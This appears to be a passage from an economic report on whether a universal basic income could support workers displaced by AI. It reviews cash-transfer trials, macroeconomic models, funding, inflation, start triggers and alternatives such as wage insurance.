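The effect of unconditional cash on work depends a good deal on the size and length of the payments. People rarely change their working lives for $1,600 a year, or for a payment that will stop in a few months. The OpenResearch payments were larger and lasted longer than those in most American pilots, and their effect on work grew over the three years. But the gap between recipients and the comparison group narrowed towards the end, when recipients also made more effort to find jobs.

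The negative income tax reduced the reward for working, the Finnish trial raised it, and the other payments did not change it. This helps to explain why the largest falls in work among low-income families occurred in the 1970s, although women's work has also changed since then. Many wives then earned a small second income that the family could do without. Wives with full-time jobs today would probably respond more like the husbands of the 1970s, but nobody has run a large negative income tax experiment since then to test this.

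The Finnish trial enrolled unemployed people, who had no hours to cut, so it could hardly have found a fall in work. In the German trial, most participants had steady jobs and no family to care for. The OpenResearch participants included many parents and people in their twenties, and work appears to have fallen more among those in their twenties than among older recipients.

A payment also adds less to a person's income when it replaces other benefits. Finland deducted the €560 from other benefits, so an unemployed person's income stayed the same. Illinois passed a law to protect OpenResearch participants' food aid and welfare payments, but some participants in Texas may have lost food aid. The charities also excluded people on disability benefits or in public housing, who had the most benefits to lose. A national floor that replaced existing benefits would have a smaller income effect than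 a pilot that paid the same amount on top of them.

### What did people do with the time?

Participants in the OpenResearch study recorded their days in a phone app. Recipients spent most of the time they gained by working less on leisure, and some of it on travel unrelated to work. Vivalt and colleagues can rule out even small increases in time spent on child care, exercise or job search. Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues (2026), in *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics*, report little change in how couples in the study divided the work at home.

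There is only weak evidence that a basic income lets people hold out for a better job, as its supporters often hope. OpenResearch recipients' spells without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the comparison group's, which averaged 7.8 months. Recipients were more likely to apply for a job, but they sent fewer applications. They did not end up in better jobs, and the researchers can rule out wage gains of more than 58 cents an hour. German recipients spent about half an hour a week looking for other jobs, while the comparison group spent almost an hour.

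The results for training are slightly more encouraging. OpenResearch recipients in their twenties seem to have studied more, but the difference may be due to chance, and older recipients studied slightly less. In Germany, the share in training or education was about 3 percentage points higher among recipients, which may also be due to chance. Some data from the 1970s experiments show more young people staying in school. OpenResearch recipients also became more interested in starting a business, but few did so.

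Effects on health and happiness vary between countries. OpenResearch recipients reported better mental health and life satisfaction in the first year, but these gains disappeared by the second, and their physical health did not improve. They were also 4.2 percentage points more likely to report a disability, perhaps because they could afford to see a doctor and get a diagnosis. In Germany, Bohmann and colleagues found that recipients' mental health and life satisfaction improved significantly. They also report that recipients gave almost 8% of the money to charity, family and friends.

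Finnish recipients reported less stress, depression and loneliness than the comparison group, but only 31% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group answered the survey, and those who did may have been the ones who were doing well. In interviews with 81 recipients, some said the money had allowed them to volunteer or care for relatives. According to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, the money mainly helped people who were already active to do more, and did not solve the problems of those who were struggling.

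### What the experiments cannot show

None of the randomised trials paid people for life. Workers in their thirties who give up a job for three years risk their later career, and most will not do it. A permanent payment would remove part of that risk, and the Seattle and Denver results suggest that people would then reduce their work more. The reduction might also be concentrated at ages that recent trials have hardly studied. The OpenResearch and German trials accepted nobody over 40, yet people in their fifties accounted for much of the lost earnings in the Seattle and Denver experiment.

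There were also only 1,000 recipients across two states, so employers had no reason to raise wages or redesign jobs for them, and prices did not change. A national floor could change wages, jobs and prices, and economists have to use models of the whole economy to estimate how. It might also shift attitudes, since someone whose friends all work may feel odd staying at home, but would feel less so if many neighbours did the same.

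No trial taxed anyone to pay for the cash. About 140,000 donors funded the German trial, according to the research institute DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*, and governments and charities funded the others out of existing money. The results therefore leave out everyone who would pay more in new tax than they received. In the United States, that group would include most of the people who earn most of the income, and they would face a higher marginal tax rate without any net gain. In most recent trials, even net recipients kept the full payment as they earned more, so the results would understate how much less they would work under a tax-funded floor.

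Nearly all the evidence comes from places where people who wanted a job could usually find one. During the OpenResearch study, the wages of low-paid workers were rising fast. If machines took over much of the work, many recipients would have no job to give up.

The Gary experiment comes closest to testing how an income floor would affect workers displaced by technology. Steelworks there laid off many workers early on. As jobs came back, recipients returned to work more slowly than the comparison group, and Moffitt thinks they were using the payments as a form of unemployment insurance. An income floor would likewise support displaced workers while jobs were scarce, but it might also delay their return to work if new jobs appeared.

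## What would a national floor do to work, prices and growth?

Unlike the trials, a national floor would raise taxes on people who pay in more than they receive, and the whole economy would adjust. Households with a guaranteed income would need smaller savings, which would leave less money for investment. Employers would compete for fewer hours of work, which could push wages up, but lower investment would leave workers with less equipment, so they would produce less. Over decades, the floor could change how many young people study, because higher taxes reduce the gain from a well-paid career.

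### How much of the next dollar would a worker keep?

Under Rossbach and Widerquist's plan to pay $16,000 per adult, net recipients lose 50 cents of each extra dollar to the surtax, and they still pay the existing taxes. A single worker earning just under the break-even point of $32,000 pays 12% federal income tax on the next dollar and 7.65% payroll tax. The combined marginal rate is

50% + 12% + 7.65% = 69.65%,

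which leaves about 30 cents. State income tax could take more. A single parent of two on $50,000 would also lose about 21 cents of the earned income tax credit, and would keep only about 9 cents.

The surtax stops above the break-even point, so a single worker earning $33,000 would keep about 80 cents of the next dollar, minus whatever new tax Congress chose to cover the floor's net cost.

Congress could lower the take-back rate, but this would raise the break-even point and the cost. The households that gain under the original plan have about $2.1 trillion of other income, so each percentage point off the rate would cost about $21 billion for them alone.

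| Take-back rate | Combined marginal rate | Break-even point for a single person | Gain of a single person on $30,000 | Extra net cost, before counting new recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 70% | $32,000 | $1,000 | None |
| 40% | about 60% | $40,000 | $4,000 | $210 billion |
| 30% | about 50% | $53,333 | $7,000 | $420 billion |

With a 30% take-back rate, the net cost would exceed $1.2 trillion. People earning under $32,000 would have more reason to work, but those earning between $32,000 and $53,333 would have less, because they would now face the take-back and their marginal rate would rise from about 20% to 50%.

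### Three models of the whole economy

Economists estimate how such changes add up using general-equilibrium models, which simulate many households that differ in age, skill and luck. Each household chooses how much to work and save. Wages and returns on savings adjust until firms demand exactly as much labour and capital as households supply, and the government adjusts a tax until its budget balances. Researchers fit the model to the American economy, then compare the results with and without a UBI. They express welfare in terms of consumption, so a 4% gain makes a household as well off as consuming 4% more every year would.

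Daruich and Fernández (2024), in *Universal Basic Income*, model parents who decide how much to invest in their children's skills and how much money to give them, and young people who decide whether to go to college. In the model, the government pays $8,000 a year per person on top of existing benefits and funds it with a higher tax on wages, which raises the average marginal tax rate on labour income from about a third to two-thirds. In the long run, people work 21.3% fewer hours and parents invest 11.4% less in their children's skills. Welfare falls by 5.9% for adults alive when the UBI starts and by 21.9% for people born into the economy that results. They find that the fall in parents' investment causes most of the loss.

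A UBI looks much better in the model in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Universal Basic Income Programs* (Luduvice 2019, revised 2024). Each household receives $12,000 a year in place of food aid, the earned income tax credit and other means-tested support. To fund this, a consumption tax rises from 4.3% to 23.6%. The share of households in work falls from 78.0% to 72.6%, and output falls by 7.8%. Yet newborns can expect a welfare gain of 3.9%, because they have more leisure and more protection against bad luck.

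In *Universal Basic Income and Progressive Consumption Taxes*, Conesa, Li and Li (2020) study replacing income tax as well as means-tested benefits with a UBI and a consumption tax that is heavier on luxuries than on basics such as food and rent. In the long run, a UBI of between about $10,000 and $20,000 per household makes both college graduates and everyone else better off. But even the payment that maximises average welfare, $25,000, benefits only 23.5% of the people alive during the transition.

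The same researchers were more pessimistic in the version they published three years later, *A quantitative evaluation of universal basic income* (Li, Conesa and Li, 2023). They find that every reform they consider makes a huge majority of existing households worse off, and that the losses grow with the size of the payment. The change in their results may be partly because the published model includes learning by doing, so people who work less also gain less skill.

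All three models estimate the eventual size of the economy, not a permanent change in its growth rate. Output ends up 19.5% lower in Daruich and Fernández's model, which would lower growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year if the fall took 30 years. The 7.8% fall in Luduvice's model would lower growth by about 0.3 points a year over the same period.

### Why do the models disagree?

| Model | Yearly payment | New tax | Existing benefits | Long-run output | Long-run welfare |
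|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daruich and Fernández | $8,000 per person | On wages | Kept | −19.5% | −21.9% |
| Daruich and Fernández | $8,000 per person | On consumption | Kept | −7.1% | +7.2% |
| Luduvice | $12,000 per household | On consumption | Replaced | −7.8% | +3.9% |
| Luduvice | $1,440 per household | On consumption | Replaced | +13.6% | +2.8% |

The choice of tax explains much of the gap. When Daruich and Fernández fund the same UBI with a consumption tax, which also reaches existing wealth, their results come close to Luduvice's. But the tax rate has to rise by 38 percentage points, and most of the gain comes from the tax. In their model, if the government raises the consumption tax by the same 38 points and uses the money to cut taxes on wages instead of paying a UBI, the long-run gain is 14.4%, twice the gain with the UBI.

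The welfare gain in Luduvice's model also depends on an assumption about public spending. In the main version, government spending stays at 20% of output, so it falls by 7.8% when output does. Models of this kind usually count the tax saved but not the value of the lost services. When Luduvice keeps public spending and debt at their original levels, the consumption tax has to rise to 27.9%, and the gain shrinks from 3.9% to 0.4%.

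The models also differ on what happens when a UBI replaces existing benefits. In Luduvice's model, a small UBI that costs no more than the benefits it replaces raises the share of households in work from 78% to 90%. This is partly because means tests no longer penalise people who earn or save, and partly because many poor households lose most of their support and have to work. Conesa and colleagues study nearly the same reform, with a payment of just under $2,500 per working-age household, and find that it shifts money from poor to rich and lowers welfare. Luduvice's result depends on a fixed cost of working, such as commuting, which makes a job with few hours hardly worth taking. Without that cost, the small UBI reduces welfare by 1%.

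Of the three studies, only Daruich and Fernández's includes parents' decisions about their children's skills, and those decisions produce its largest losses. No trial has lasted long enough to test how strongly parents would react. The study is a good reason to worry about funding a floor from wages, but the size of the long-run loss is uncertain.

### What do the models assume about automation?

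Luduvice and Conesa and colleagues leave automation out. In their models, anyone who wants to work at the going wage has a job.

In an appendix, Daruich and Fernández test the UBI in an economy with more job loss. They raise the share of workers who lose their jobs over 24 years from 0.5% to as much as 15%, with college graduates at less risk, and compare this economy with and without the UBI. For adults alive at the start, the loss from the UBI shrinks slightly, from 5.9% to 5.7%, because the payment cushions people who could not prepare. For later generations, the loss grows from 21.9% to 30.7%. Fewer people have wages to tax, so the average marginal tax rate has to rise by 41 points instead of 34.5.

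Daruich and Fernández test what happens when jobs become less secure, but not when income moves from workers to owners of capital. In their model, capital receives a fixed third of income however many jobs disappear. They acknowledge that a full model of automation would have to specify who gains from the technology. If the gains went to owners and the government taxed them, the remaining workers would not have to carry the whole cost.

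An income floor does better in models that explicitly include automation. Basic Income Today's *Well-designed UBI can make automation welfare-improving for all US workers* summarises a 2021 study by Benzell and co-authors, who simulate 17 regions of the world. They find that automation with a well-designed UBI can benefit American workers of every age and skill level. This need not contradict Daruich and Fernández, who ask whether people in an automated economy are better off with a UBI than without one. Automation could raise incomes so much that workers gained overall even if the UBI wasted part of the increase.

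*Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* models an economy in which automation always lowers the labour share in the long run. If workers could choose the taxes, they would eventually tax capital more heavily than labour to fund a partial UBI. While automation was under way, they would prefer lower taxes on capital and smaller payments, and this would raise their welfare by only 0.7%.

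### Do work incentives still matter when jobs are scarce?

Supporters of a floor often argue that once machines have left too few jobs, it cannot matter if people work less. Suppose 110 people want 100 jobs and wages cannot fall. If five choose to live on the guaranteed income, 105 still compete for the jobs and output stays the same. If wages can fall, everyone may find work, but at very low pay. Employers do not usually pay more for an hour of work than it adds to output, so a person who gives up a job at $5 an hour reduces output by only about $5 an hour.

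Before investment adjusts, the percentage fall in output is roughly the percentage fall in hours worked multiplied by labour's share of national income. A 10% fall in hours reduces output by about 6% if the labour share is 60%, and by about 2% if it is 20%. The supporters' argument is therefore weak while most national income comes from work, but it becomes stronger as the labour share falls.

It also matters who works less. Software may leave clerks without jobs while hospitals cannot find enough nurses and surgeons. People whose skills remain scarce will tend to be well paid, so a floor funded from high incomes would raise their taxes the most. Unemployed clerks could not replace surgeons who retired early because of those taxes.

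#### A lasting shortage or a slow move between jobs?

Even in the permanent displacement scenario, with 6% fewer workers, most people still have jobs. Dynan and colleagues also stress that the speed of the change matters. If demand for a skill shrinks slowly, older workers retire and younger ones train for something else, so fewer people lose their jobs.

A generous floor can slow displaced workers' move into new jobs. Suppose a displaced clerk who lives alone could take a full-time job in a care home for $32,000. Under the $16,000 plan, the surtax would take $16,000 of that and existing federal taxes would take about $4,100. The clerk would have about $27,900 with the job and $16,000 without it, so the job would add less than $6 an hour. The care home might have to raise wages, which would help its staff but make care more expensive.

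Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* argues against paying people while AI is eliminating jobs, because many would stay at home instead of finding new work. Its example is translators. AI made translation cheaper, so customers bought more of it. Some translators moved into legal and medical texts, which still need human checks, some used AI to work faster, and others left. A high guaranteed income would give translators less reason to retrain. But the article goes too far in predicting that a universal income would itself create a jobless society, since $1,000 a month reduced employment by about 4 percentage points in the largest recent American trial.

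Bastani and Waldenström warn that a UBI today would weaken incentives to study and work. They think some mixture of cash and free services may be the only sensible policy if the economy one day needs much less human labour, but in 2024 they considered that a long way off.

A government could use data on vacancies and wages to help tell the two situations apart. If employers in some sectors advertise for months and raise their pay, the economy still needs workers, and a floor with a high take-back rate would do harm. If vacancies are rare in nearly every occupation and pay keeps falling, the floor would discourage little work because few jobs are available.

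### Would a floor cause inflation?

Musk says that his universal high income would not cause inflation, because AI and robots will increase production "far in excess of the increase in the money supply". Reason agrees that AI will probably push prices down. Whether that would be enough to prevent inflation depends on how large the payments are and where the money comes from.

A tax-funded floor raises total spending only if recipients spend more of each dollar than the people taxed to fund it would have. If recipients spend 90 cents and those taxpayers would have spent 40, moving $784 billion adds $392 billion in spending, or 1.3% of GDP. If many people and machines were idle, firms could produce the extra goods. Otherwise prices would rise somewhat, or the central bank would raise interest rates to prevent it. The increase in demand would happen once unless the transfer grew faster than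 the economy.

If the government created the money instead, payers would keep theirs, and spending would rise by about $706 billion. It would also add to the money supply every year. When people keep spending money at the same pace, prices rise by roughly the growth in money minus the growth in output. Musk's argument relies on this, and it is sound within limits. If output grows by 5% a year and the money supply is $20 trillion, the government can create $1 trillion without raising prices. But that is only about $2,900 a year for each of 340 million people. Creating the full $4.86 trillion that the poverty-level UBI pays out, without taxing any of it back, would require output to grow by about 24% in a year to avoid raising prices. Banks, which normally create most new money by lending, would also have to create none.

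The United States borrowed, rather than raising taxes, to pay for the large cheques it sent out in 2020 and 2021, and inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022. Shortages of goods and high energy prices also contributed, so economists cannot attribute the whole rise to the cheques.

A floor funded by a consumption tax raises consumer prices once, when the tax goes up. In Luduvice's model, $12,000 then buys about as much as $10,100 did before the reform.

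#### Housing and other goods in short supply

A floor also changes what people buy. In the American spending data that Conesa and colleagues use, basic goods make up 54.5% of spending by the poorest 1% of working households and 18.8% of spending by the richest 1%. Rent alone makes up 20.3% for the poorest and 1.5% for the richest. Moving money from rich to poor therefore raises demand for rented homes, even if total spending hardly changes. Farmers and factories can produce more food and clothing fairly quickly, but adding homes in a crowded city may take years.

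The effect on rents depends on how strongly builders and tenants respond to prices. If demand for homes rises by 10%, rents rise by about

10% ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity),

where the elasticities measure how much more landlords offer, and how much less space tenants take, when rents rise by 1%. Suppose that tenants' elasticity is 0.5. In a city where builders respond strongly, with an elasticity of 1.5, rents rise by 5%. In a city where nobody can build, they rise by 20%.

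For a tenant who pays $1,000 a month, that is $600 a year in the first city and $2,400 in the second. A single person earning $28,000 gains $2,000 from the $16,000 plan. That tenant would keep most of the gain in the first city, but in the second the whole gain would go to the landlord and the tenant would be $400 worse off. A floor would make it easier to leave, since the state would pay the same amount in a cheaper town and people without jobs would no longer need to live near an office. For those who stayed, a larger payment would again partly go to higher rents unless the city allowed more building.

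## Who would bear the costs of the transition?

The models of the whole economy average over people whom the transition would affect very differently. Some would lose their jobs, and others would lose benefits they rely on or pay the new taxes. The government would also have to make the payments long before automation had made the country much richer.

### Workers who lose their jobs

Losing a long-held job usually costs far more than a few months' wages. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) uses Pennsylvania records to follow people who left an employer between 1980 and 1986 after at least six years there. Those who left in mass layoffs still earned 25% less than expected six years later, and their earnings had barely recovered since the third year. Workers who left firms that were not shrinking caught up within three to five years.

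These figures leave out people who stopped working, because the study counted only those who earned something in every calendar year. Former factory workers who found other factory jobs earned 18% to 20% less than expected, while those who left manufacturing earned 38% less. Jacobson and colleagues estimate that long-term losses would have been only 30% smaller if all of Pennsylvania had had a job market as strong as the one around Philadelphia.

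In *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018) studied people in Washington State who lost their jobs in the Great Recession. These workers' earnings fell mainly because their hourly pay dropped and then recovered slowly.

Telephone operators are a close historical parallel to office workers whom software replaces. Between 1920 and 1940, the American telephone company AT&T installed, city by city, mechanical switches that did the operators' work. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that the number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80% as soon as a city switched. Ten years later, women who had been operators before the change were less likely to have a job than their counterparts in other cities, and those who did work were in lower-paid occupations. A government survey in two of the cities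 found that 51 of 78 displaced operators had work a year later, many at lower pay after a spell of unemployment.

Young women who reached working age after telephone exchanges were automated were as likely to have a job as before, because employers hired more secretaries and restaurant staff. The lasting cost therefore fell on the women who were already telephone operators. But new jobs were slower to appear in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, so later generations cannot count on the same recovery.

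Employment in an area can also recover without the new jobs going to the people who lost theirs. Dynan and colleagues cite research by David Autor and co-authors on the American areas that competed most directly with Chinese imports in the 2000s. Employment there generally returned to its earlier level, but almost entirely because other people took the new jobs.

Job loss can damage health too. In research that Dynan and colleagues review, long-serving men who lost their jobs were much more likely to die in the following year than similar men who kept theirs, and some of the difference remained two decades later. Areas more exposed to the North American Free Trade Agreement had higher death rates for 15 years, especially among men of working age. An Austrian study of plant closures found much smaller effects. Spending on antidepressants rose, but total health care costs changed little.

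#### How much would a floor replace?

The table applies Rossbach and Widerquist's poverty-level plan to single workers who lose some or all of their earnings. The plan provides $16,000 per adult and imposes a 50% surtax up to the break-even point. The table leaves out existing taxes and benefits.

| Earnings before | Earnings after | Loss | Extra money from the floor | Share of the loss replaced |
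|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 | $15,000 | 50% |
| $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 | $16,000 | 27% |
| $150,000 | $0 | $150,000 | $16,000 | 11% |
| $40,000 | $24,800 (38% less) | $15,200 | $3,600 | 24% |
| $60,000 | $45,000 (25% less) | $15,000 | $0 | 0% |

The last row is the most troubling because it covers people who move to lower-paid jobs, the loss that the Pennsylvania study measured. Someone who earns $15,000 a year less for the rest of their career gets nothing from the floor if their new wage is above the $32,000 break-even point. Wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference between an old wage and a new one, would suit them better.

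A working partner further reduces the help an income floor provides. If a lawyer earning $150,000 loses their job and their partner earns $50,000, the couple gains $7,000 from the floor, less than 5% of the lost salary.

Many Americans also lose their health insurance with their job. Unless they qualified for public insurance, they would have to buy a policy out of the $16,000. Years without work can also reduce a person's Social Security pension.

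### People who already receive benefits

A UBI that replaced existing benefits would move money away from many of the people who now depend on them. Dynan and colleagues quote the economists Hilary Hoynes and Jesse Rothstein, who found in 2019 that a much larger share of the money would go to households with no children, elderly or disabled members, and that much more would go to middle-income households relative to poor ones.

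Suppose a single parent of two earns $20,000 and receives $22,000 in benefits: $7,000 from the earned income tax credit, $6,000 in food aid and $9,000 towards rent. If a UBI of $12,000 per adult replaced all three, the family would lose $10,000 a year, almost a quarter of its income, before paying any new tax. A childless worker who earned the same wage and received no benefits would gain $12,000.

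The poverty-level plan is more generous to children, but it would not help this family if it replaced their benefits. They would receive $16,000 for the parent and $8,000 for each child, then pay $10,000 in surtax, leaving them with the same $22,000 they had before. The childless worker would gain $6,000.

Pensioners could lose a lot too. A retired person on the average Social Security pension would lose more than $7,500 a year if a $15,000 annual payment replaced it.

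The government could prevent these losses by keeping existing benefits, as Rossbach and Widerquist assume, or by guaranteeing that no family receives less than before, as Santens proposes. Either choice limits the savings from other programs and keeps many of the means tests and forms that supporters of a UBI hope to abolish.

### People who pay the new taxes

A new tax that takes a small part of a high income can take a larger part of what is left after fixed commitments. Suppose the government adds ten percentage points of tax on income above $241,000, roughly where the top 5% begins. Someone who earns $400,000 would pay $15,900 more, or 4% of their income. If existing taxes take $130,000, and a mortgage, student loans and child care take another $170,000, the new tax would take 16% of the remaining $100,000.

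They would still have about $84,000 to spend, so hardship is a weak argument against the tax. Fixed commitments such as mortgages are a better argument for raising it gradually. A family can move to a cheaper house over several years, but if many families had to sell at once, prices would fall and some would owe more than their homes were worth.

People on ordinary incomes could find the tax harder to afford. If taxpayers between the median and the top 1% had to contribute 6.3% of their income to fund a poverty-level income floor, a single person on $60,000 would pay about $3,800 a year and receive no net benefit unless their income fell.

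#### Good years and bad years

Some of the people who pay for the floor would lose their own jobs to AI. A tax on annual income stops when earnings stop, so it is easier on them than a yearly tax on their homes or savings. But it can still come at a bad time. Suppose an employer dismisses a manager on $200,000 in December with a year's salary as severance. The manager's income for that year is $400,000, so they pay the extra $15,900 in tax. The next year they earn nothing and receive $16,000 from the floor, almost the same amount as that extra tax.

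A tax on annual income also treats a single high-income year like lasting wealth. Two people might each earn $2 million over ten years. One earns $200,000 every year and never pays the new tax. The other earns $100,000 in nine of the years and $1.1 million in the year when they sell a small business, and pays $85,900. Someone with $20 million in shares who lives on $200,000 of dividends and sells none of them also pays nothing.

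The government could average each person's income over several years before applying the top rate. The seller's average is $200,000, so they would owe no extra tax. The United States allowed most taxpayers to average their income until 1986. Averaging would also give displaced professionals a refund when their income collapsed. But it makes tax returns more complicated and raises less money, since some of the income above the threshold each year belongs to people whose income is unusually high that year.

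### Payments come before growth

A floor costs money from the day it starts, while the extra revenue from automation would build up over decades. In Dynan and colleagues' scenario of permanent displacement, the economy is 9% larger than it would otherwise have been after 10 years, 21% larger after 20 and 35% larger after 30. The table applies their 15% tax rate on the new capital income to a $29.4 trillion economy, about the size of the American economy in 2024, with the assumption that job losses gradually raise the floor's net cost from $784 billion to $944 billion.

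| Years after the start | Extra revenue from growth | Net cost of the floor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $784 billion | −$784 billion |
| 10 | $396 billion | $837 billion | −$441 billion |
| 20 | $925 billion | $891 billion | +$34 billion |
| 30 | $1.54 trillion | $944 billion | +$597 billion |

On these figures, growth would take almost 20 years to pay for the floor, even if Congress spent none of the extra revenue on anything else. The shortfalls until then would total about $8 trillion before interest, more than a quarter of a year's GDP. The government would have to cover them with new taxes on high incomes or by borrowing, when its debt already equals about a year's GDP.

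Anthropic treats borrowing as the normal response to a sudden rise in unemployment but thinks lasting displacement needs permanent funding. It warns that large deficits and recent inflation may limit how much the United States can spend. If a fiscal crisis coincided with the job losses, Anthropic would favour measures that need no new spending, such as moving money within existing budgets.

A tax on share values could bring in money earlier than a tax on profits. Mills proposes such a tax, payable in companies' own shares. Investors who expect AI to raise profits bid up share prices before the profits arrive, so the tax would collect part of the gain in advance. If the profits then failed to appear, both share prices and tax revenue would fall.

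### When should payments start?

A government that started paying the full floor now would not need to decide when the crisis had begun, and people who lost their jobs early would be covered like those who lost them later. But this is the most expensive option, and its high marginal tax rates would discourage work while employers still needed workers.

#### A small payment that grows

A modest UBI could start now and rise automatically with capital income. Targeted benefits currently do more for poor people, so the early payments would be useful mainly for building the register of recipients and the payment system a larger floor would need.

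However, the payment might grow too slowly. In the permanent displacement scenario, capital income rises by 87.5% over 30 years. A payment that started at the $4,500 a year Santens proposes and grew at the same rate would reach only about $8,400, roughly half of the poverty-level floor. The share of adults in work falls by about five percentage points in the scenario, so Congress could close the gap by also adding about $1,500 to the annual payment for each point of decline.

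#### An index of job losses

Mills would instead pass the tax now and let it take effect only if a "Job Disruption Index" rose far enough. The index is

(100 − E) + U + 2 × (inflation − wage growth) × E/100,

where E is the percentage of people aged 25 to 54 with a job. U is the gap between the official unemployment rate and a broader one that includes people who want full-time work but can find only part-time work. Mills puts the normal level at 22. The tax would start after the index had stayed above 37 for six months, and stop at a lower level, such as 33. By his estimate, the index would have peaked at 35 after the 2008 financial crisis and at nearly 30 in the pandemic, so neither would have started the tax.

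The threshold may be too high for the future Mills has in mind. The permanent displacement scenario has 6% fewer workers, which would lower E from about 80 to 75. If U stayed at its normal level of 3 and wages kept up with prices, the index would be 25 + 3 + 0 = 28. It would reach 37 only if wages also grew six percentage points a year more slowly than prices.

The index also counts a pay cut only while pay is falling. If wages dropped by a tenth in one year and then rose in line with prices, the last term would return to zero, and the tax could stop while workers were still a tenth poorer.

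Even if the tax started, the first payments would be small. Mills's model begins in 2032, when all companies are worth a combined $96 trillion, with a quarterly tax of 0.176% of share values. If 267 million adults shared 60% of the revenue, each would receive about $1,500 a year. Limiting payments to people in need would make each payment larger.

#### Levels of unemployment

Anthropic would use the unemployment rate as its main trigger because it is familiar and frequently measured. The rate was 4.3% when the company published its framework in June 2026, according to Fortune. If 10 million people permanently lost their work, the rate would rise by only two points, to about 6%, because most of them would leave the labour force. That is far below the 10% at which Anthropic would extend unemployment insurance, and further below the record level at which it would consider a UBI.

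Anthropic also recommends watching participation, underemployment, wages and the labour share, but does not set a level for any of them. A trigger based on the share of adults in work would detect this kind of job loss much better.

#### Delay, manipulation and cause

The US Extended Benefits programme, which since 1970 has automatically lengthened unemployment insurance in states where unemployment is high, has a poor record. Anthropic notes that it can start late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. A national floor with a trigger would face the same problem. Under Mills's plan, people who lost their jobs early would wait for the index to reach 37, then for another six months, and then for the first tax payments to arrive. If jobs disappeared slowly, that could take years.

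A threshold also gives tiny statistical differences large financial consequences. Mills's tax would raise about $580 billion a year from companies worth $96 trillion if the index were just above 37, and nothing if it were just below. Companies would have a strong reason to dispute the figures, and politicians who opposed the tax would have a reason to interfere with them. Mills suggests checking official statistics against other public and private data. It would also help to start the tax at a very low rate as soon as the index rose above its normal level, because small differences in the index would then matter less.

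Neither trigger requires officials to prove that AI caused a particular job loss. But an ordinary recession can set off a low trigger. American unemployment reached 10% in October 2009, for reasons unrelated to AI. This does little harm if the response is temporary, as Anthropic's would be at that level. Before starting a permanent floor, though, a government would need some evidence that the jobs were not coming back.

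### How quickly can a government pay people?

The pandemic tested two ways of sending out money quickly. President Trump signed the law authorising the first round of cheques on 27 March 2020, and payments began to reach bank accounts about two weeks later. The tax office could move fast because it already had account details for many people who had filed returns. Many states ran unemployment insurance on old computer systems that could not handle the number of claims. According to Anthropic, these states took months to introduce emergency extensions and made billions of dollars of improper payments.

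Congress's auditors found that about $1.4 billion of the first round of cheques, or about 0.5%, had gone to people who had died. The same error rate on a UBI with a gross cost of $4.86 trillion a year would misdirect $24 billion annually. A permanent programme should do better than one that officials put together in a fortnight, if it keeps its register up to date.

Income tests caused a different problem. The tax office based the first cheques on incomes from 2018 or 2019. A single person without children who had earned more than $99,000 in those years and lost their job in March 2020 received nothing that spring, and had to claim the money on a tax return the following year. A negative income tax based on past tax returns would cause the same delay.

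People who did not file tax returns, many of them very poor, often had to register before they could receive a cheque. Finding them would be harder in countries with weaker administration, since only 52% of the world's population has any social protection, according to Anthropic.

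## Would other policies serve displaced workers better?

An income floor pays people who lose their jobs for any reason, but it replaces only part of a good wage and takes back much of what they earn in their next job. Other policies would help displaced workers find jobs, create jobs for them, or give them a share of the income that machines generate. The table compares these policies with the poverty-level floor of $16,000 per adult.

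| Policy | Whom it reaches | If jobs never return | Rough yearly cost in the United States | Effect on job search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income floor | Everyone on a low income | Keeps paying | $784 billion net, or $944 billion after 10 million job losses | Weakens it |
| Longer unemployment insurance | People who recently lost a job | Pays until the benefit runs out | Up to $90 billion for 3 million people | Weakens it until the benefit is about to end |
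| Wage insurance | People who take a worse-paid job | Pays nothing to people without work | About $23 billion for 3 million people | Strengthens it |
| Retraining | People who can learn a new occupation | Only changes who gets the remaining jobs | Depends on the course | Delays it during the course |
| Wage subsidies | People with jobs | Must grow as wages fall | Up to $490 billion to lift payroll tax from the first $20,000 of pay | Strengthens it |
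| Public jobs | People who are able to work | Keep paying | $320 billion in wages for 10 million people | Weakens the search for private jobs that pay less |
| Capital stakes or a public fund | Everyone | Pay more as profits grow | About $20 trillion of shares, once, to earn $784 billion a year | Small, unless the payments are large |

These costs are rough estimates. The figures of 3 million and 10 million people come from Dynan and colleagues' scenarios of temporary and permanent displacement. The insurance costs assume a former wage of $60,000 and, for wage insurance, a new wage of $45,000.

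### Support until the next job

A government could expand unemployment insurance faster than it could build a new programme, and officials would not have to determine why a worker's job disappeared. Someone who had earned $60,000 a year would receive about $30,000 a year, nearly twice what the floor pays, unless their state's benefit cap reduced the payment. But unemployment insurance leaves out many people in gig or informal work, whose unemployment is hard to define and measure.

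Longer benefits also reduce the urgency of finding work. Dynan and colleagues cite research by Marinescu and Skandalis, who found that unemployed people search harder and accept lower pay as their benefits near an end. Landais, Michaillat and Saez found that benefits should be more generous when jobs are scarce, since slower searches then do less harm to the economy.

Unemployment insurance stops when a person takes a job, even one that pays far less than the old one, but wage insurance then replaces part of the lost pay. Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for people who lost their jobs because of international trade, offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 or over. It paid up to half of the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years. Congress let the programme's authority lapse, so people who lost their jobs after June 2022 cannot join.

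Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, followed 76,500 people who had worked at about 1,000 firms that applied to the programme. They compared those who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs with those who were just under 50. Both groups could get training and longer unemployment benefits. Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, so they measured what happens at that age without wage insurance by studying workers whose firms the Department of Labor had turned down.

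Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job in the first two years, but the difference had disappeared after four. Excluding the subsidy, they earned $18,000 (26%) more over those four years than workers who were just too young to qualify. They spent nearly four months less out of work, and their new jobs were no worse. The extra tax they paid and the benefits they no longer claimed more than covered the government's costs.

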